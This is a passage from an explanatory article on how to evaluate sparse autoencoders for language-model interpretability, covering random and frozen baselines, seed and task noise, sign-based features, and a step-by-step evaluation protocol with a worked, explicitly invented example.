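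In further runs, Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95. Explained variance fell to 0.691, while single-feature probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. They take the small drops in the two downstream scores as further evidence that those scores don't require learned directions. A simpler explanation for the probing result is that the soft-frozen decoder's score had almost no room to fall, since single coordinates of the residual stream at this layer had an accuracy of 0.65 in SAEBench.

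The editing result is harder to dismiss, because the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder and both scored well above 0.5. RAVEL's trained mask may help explain this result, since it may find a combination of features that produces the right edit even if no single feature represents a country.

The appropriate baseline depends on which part of the autoencoder a test uses. A k-sparse probe reads the feature activations, which come from the encoder, so a baseline that freezes only the decoder can still learn the part being tested. With the encoder frozen instead, accuracy was 0.638, no better than raw coordinates and 0.08 below the trained autoencoder. An ablation subtracts feature directions, which come from the decoder, so freezing the decoder is the stricter control there. On fact editing, which also changes the activation along feature directions, the frozen-decoder baseline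 scored 0.17 below the trained autoencoder.

### Autoencoders on an untrained language model

A frozen baseline controls for the autoencoder's training. Researchers can control for the language model's training by fitting an ordinary autoencoder to the activations of a language model with random weights. Heap and others reported in 2025 that autoencoders find clean-looking features even in such models.

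Prompted by that result, Karvonen and colleagues trained two sets of TopK autoencoders on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one using the finished model and the other using the same model before its first training step. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and was trained on 100 million tokens.

The autoencoders on the fully trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR than those on the untrained model. The latter did about as well as probes on raw residual stream values, or worse, so they had not captured abstract concepts. The untrained model still contained some usable information, since a dense probe on it was right 84% of the time, compared with 94% on the trained model. A random network preserves information about which words a text contains, and a probe can infer a good deal about the text's topic or language from those words alone.

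The finished model's autoencoders scored only slightly higher than the other model's on automated interpretability, and both sets scored far higher than raw residual stream values. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about that word. Interpretability was also one of the metrics on which the soft-frozen decoder came close to full training, so it is weak evidence of learning in both kinds of comparison.

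The untrained model's autoencoders scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution against concluding that the metric is bad, because scores from different models may not be comparable. TPP measures changes in a probe's accuracy within one model, and probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy.

This is a good reason not to compare the scores, but it doesn't explain why the untrained model's score is higher. A probe with lower initial accuracy has less accuracy to lose, which should if anything reduce TPP. The score may be higher because weaker probes classify more texts by a narrow margin, so a small change to the activation reverses more of their answers. It may also be higher because an untrained model represents dentists mainly through words such as "dental", and ablating the features for those words would hardly affect the probes for other professions. If the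 second explanation is right, TPP can be high for an autoencoder that separates words, even though the researcher wants to know whether it separates concepts.

### Features without an autoencoder

Bag of Dims, the training-free method in *The Signs Were Always There*, subtracts a fixed average from each of the activation's raw dimensions and keeps only the sign of the result. A feature is a set of dimensions with an expected sign for each, and the feature's activation is the share of those dimensions whose signs match. If a feature expects +, −, +, + in four dimensions and the activation has +, −, −, +, three of the four match and the feature's activation is 0.75.

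To find the features, the method collects, for each word in the vocabulary, the other words with the most similar sign patterns. It then splits these neighbours into groups. For "France", one group contains capitals such as Paris and another contains countries such as Spain. The dimensions on which a group's members agree in sign become a feature.

The paper compares these features with those of a 16,384-feature Gemma Scope autoencoder on Gemma 3-4B, a newer Google model. For sparse probing, it uses 16,000 sign features computed from the model's output matrix alone. The budget in the table is the number of features the probe uses or the researcher ablates.

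| Budget | Probing, autoencoder | Probing, signs | TPP, autoencoder | TPP, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.027 | 0.044 |

On probing, the autoencoder does better than the sign features at every feature count up to 20, and the two tie at 50. With a single feature, the probe misclassified 11% of texts using the autoencoder and 16% using the sign features. On TPP, the autoencoder does better only with one or two features, and the sign features do better with 50.

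Even this advantage depends on which averages the paper subtracted. The probing results in the table use averages over single words. With averages over running text, the autoencoder's lead at a budget of one fell from 0.059 to 0.018 on the two datasets the paper tried. Computing these averages took a single pass over ordinary text and no labels, so using them is a fair improvement to the baseline.

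Other details favour the sign features. For TPP, the paper used a different set of 422,645 sign features, about 26 times as many as the autoencoder had. With more candidates, more will fit a class by chance. When the sign features were taken from the output matrix instead, they scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the autoencoder at every budget. The paper scaled the edits so that both methods changed the activation by the same amount, at most 2.4% of the activation's length. This makes the comparison fair, but the edits were so small that all the TPP scores are close to zero. The researchers were also testing their own method, and they used only four datasets for probing and three for TPP.

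The sign features depend on the language model's training, so they are not a random baseline. When the researchers repeated the search on an untrained Gemma 3-4B, they detected none of their 175 test concepts. The results also don't require raw dimensions to be meaningful on their own. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ have the same sign on an average of $1 - \theta/\pi$ of randomly chosen axes, so words with similar activations would share signs in almost any coordinate system.

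### Noise from random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much they differ. They paired each feature in one run with a feature in another so that the directions matched as well as possible overall. Across six existing designs on two small language models and two image models, the average cosine similarity between paired directions was about 0.71, and the average correlation between paired activations was about 0.57.

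Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, raised the averages to 0.84 and 0.78. It uses sparse coding in place of an encoder and penalises features that are active together and have very similar directions. Sparse coding makes training require more computation, and they have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

More consistent features did not improve detection. On the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, at the largest width, ConSDL's average AUC with one feature was 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the best existing designs. MP-SAE, an existing design, had feature directions almost as consistent as ConSDL's but the lowest probing scores on both language models.

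The probing averages barely changed between seeds, with standard deviations that round to 0.00, even though the features changed. A stable score therefore doesn't mean that different seeds produce the same features. Someone who wants to monitor a model with a particular feature should check whether a close match appears in other runs.

A feature that reappears across training runs is more likely to match something in the model. In artificial data with known true features, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how consistent the learned directions were and the share of the true features they recovered. But consistency alone is weak evidence, because principal component analysis gives practically the same components on every run, whether or not they match any concept.

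Scores based on fewer tasks vary more between seeds. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, single-feature accuracy on the SAEBench tasks had a standard deviation of 0.026. If two designs both vary this much and a researcher trains each three times, their average scores must differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Many published differences between designs are smaller than that.

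### Noise from few concepts, and from wording

Training more seeds doesn't help if the test covers too few concepts. Suppose the difference between two autoencoders varies from task to task with a standard deviation of $s$. With $n$ independent tasks, the average difference has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $s$ is 0.10, the standard error is 0.035 for the eight pairs of classes in SCR, 0.017 for 35 probing tasks and 0.009 for 113. The true standard errors are larger, because tasks from the same dataset are similar. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of labelled concepts makes some of their metrics noisy. They are more confident about SCR and absorption, where the differences between designs were large.

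Features can also change when the wording changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on a noun before and after adding adjectives in front of it. If features behaved like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would keep the features of "shovel" and add some for yellow. They measured the share of the original features that stop firing:

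$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{\text{features active on "shovel" but not on the same word in "yellow shovel"}}{\text{features active on "shovel"}}$$

If 40 features fire on "shovel" and 30 of them still fire after adding "yellow", the loss rate is 0.25. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, Bolik and colleagues found that the active features changed far more than people judged the meaning to change. A TopK autoencoder has a fixed number of active features, so every new one displaces an old one and some loss is unavoidable. The language model may also represent a yellow shovel differently, so the loss does not necessarily come from the autoencoder. In either case, a detector that works on plain nouns may miss the same nouns in longer descriptions.

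### A protocol for evaluations

The following steps address each of these problems, as well as several from earlier experiments:

1. Train the new autoencoder and its rivals on the same activations, with the same width and amount of data, at several values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend values from 20 to 200. Compare the designs at equal L0, using the values measured after training and not the targets.
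2. Choose the features, thresholds, layer and strength of the edit on training and validation data. Use the test data once, at the end.
3. Give a dense probe the same labelled examples, the same options for pooling tokens and the same number of attempts at tuning. For an ablation, use a method such as LEACE, prompting or fine-tuning in the same way.
4. Run a random-dictionary baseline through the whole procedure, including feature selection. Freeze the encoder to check a detection result and the decoder to check an ablation. Korznikov and colleagues advise training all three of their baselines and reading the gap on each metric separately.
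5. Repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread as well as the average. Use more than three if the expected gain is small.
6. Test on texts from another source, in other languages and with different wording.
7. For ablations and edits, report the size of the change to the activation and the damage to other abilities. Include closely related ones, such as ordinary biology when the target is hazardous biology.

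A frozen baseline takes about as long to train as the autoencoder it is compared with. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre chip, so training time is seldom a good reason to leave the baseline out.

### A claimed gain under these checks

Suppose a paper claims that its new autoencoder design is better than an old one both at detecting concepts with one feature and at removing gender from a classifier. The results in the table are invented. Each of the first four rows keeps the corrections from the rows above it.

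| Check | Detection accuracy, old → new | SCR, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| As published: one run each, old design at an L0 of 60, new at 120 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.20 → 0.32 |
| Both designs at an L0 of 120 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| Features chosen without the test texts | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| Average of five seeds (standard deviation) | 0.750 → 0.755 (0.015) | 0.21 → 0.29 (0.02) |
| Frozen encoder (detection) or frozen decoder (SCR) | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
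| Texts from another source | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.23 |
| Accuracy lost on unrelated concepts | | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| No autoencoder, same labels | 0.93 (dense probe) | 0.90 (LEACE) |

The claim about detection fails because there is no evidence that the new design has learned more about the concepts than the old one. Half of the published gain of 0.04 came from comparing the designs at different L0 values, and another 0.01 came from using the test texts to choose features. The 0.005 that remains after averaging over seeds is smaller than its standard error of about 0.009, and the old design scores slightly higher on texts from another source. Both designs still score about 0.09 above the frozen encoder, so both have learned something about the concepts.

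The results still support the claim about removing gender. The gain shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08, but that is still more than six times its standard error. The frozen versions score close to zero and hardly differ from each other, so the gain depends on what the new design learned. The gain also holds on texts from another source, and the ablation does no more damage to unrelated concepts than before. These results justify saying that the new design isolates gender better than the old one. A user who has gender labels and only wants an unbiased classifier would still do better with LEACE.
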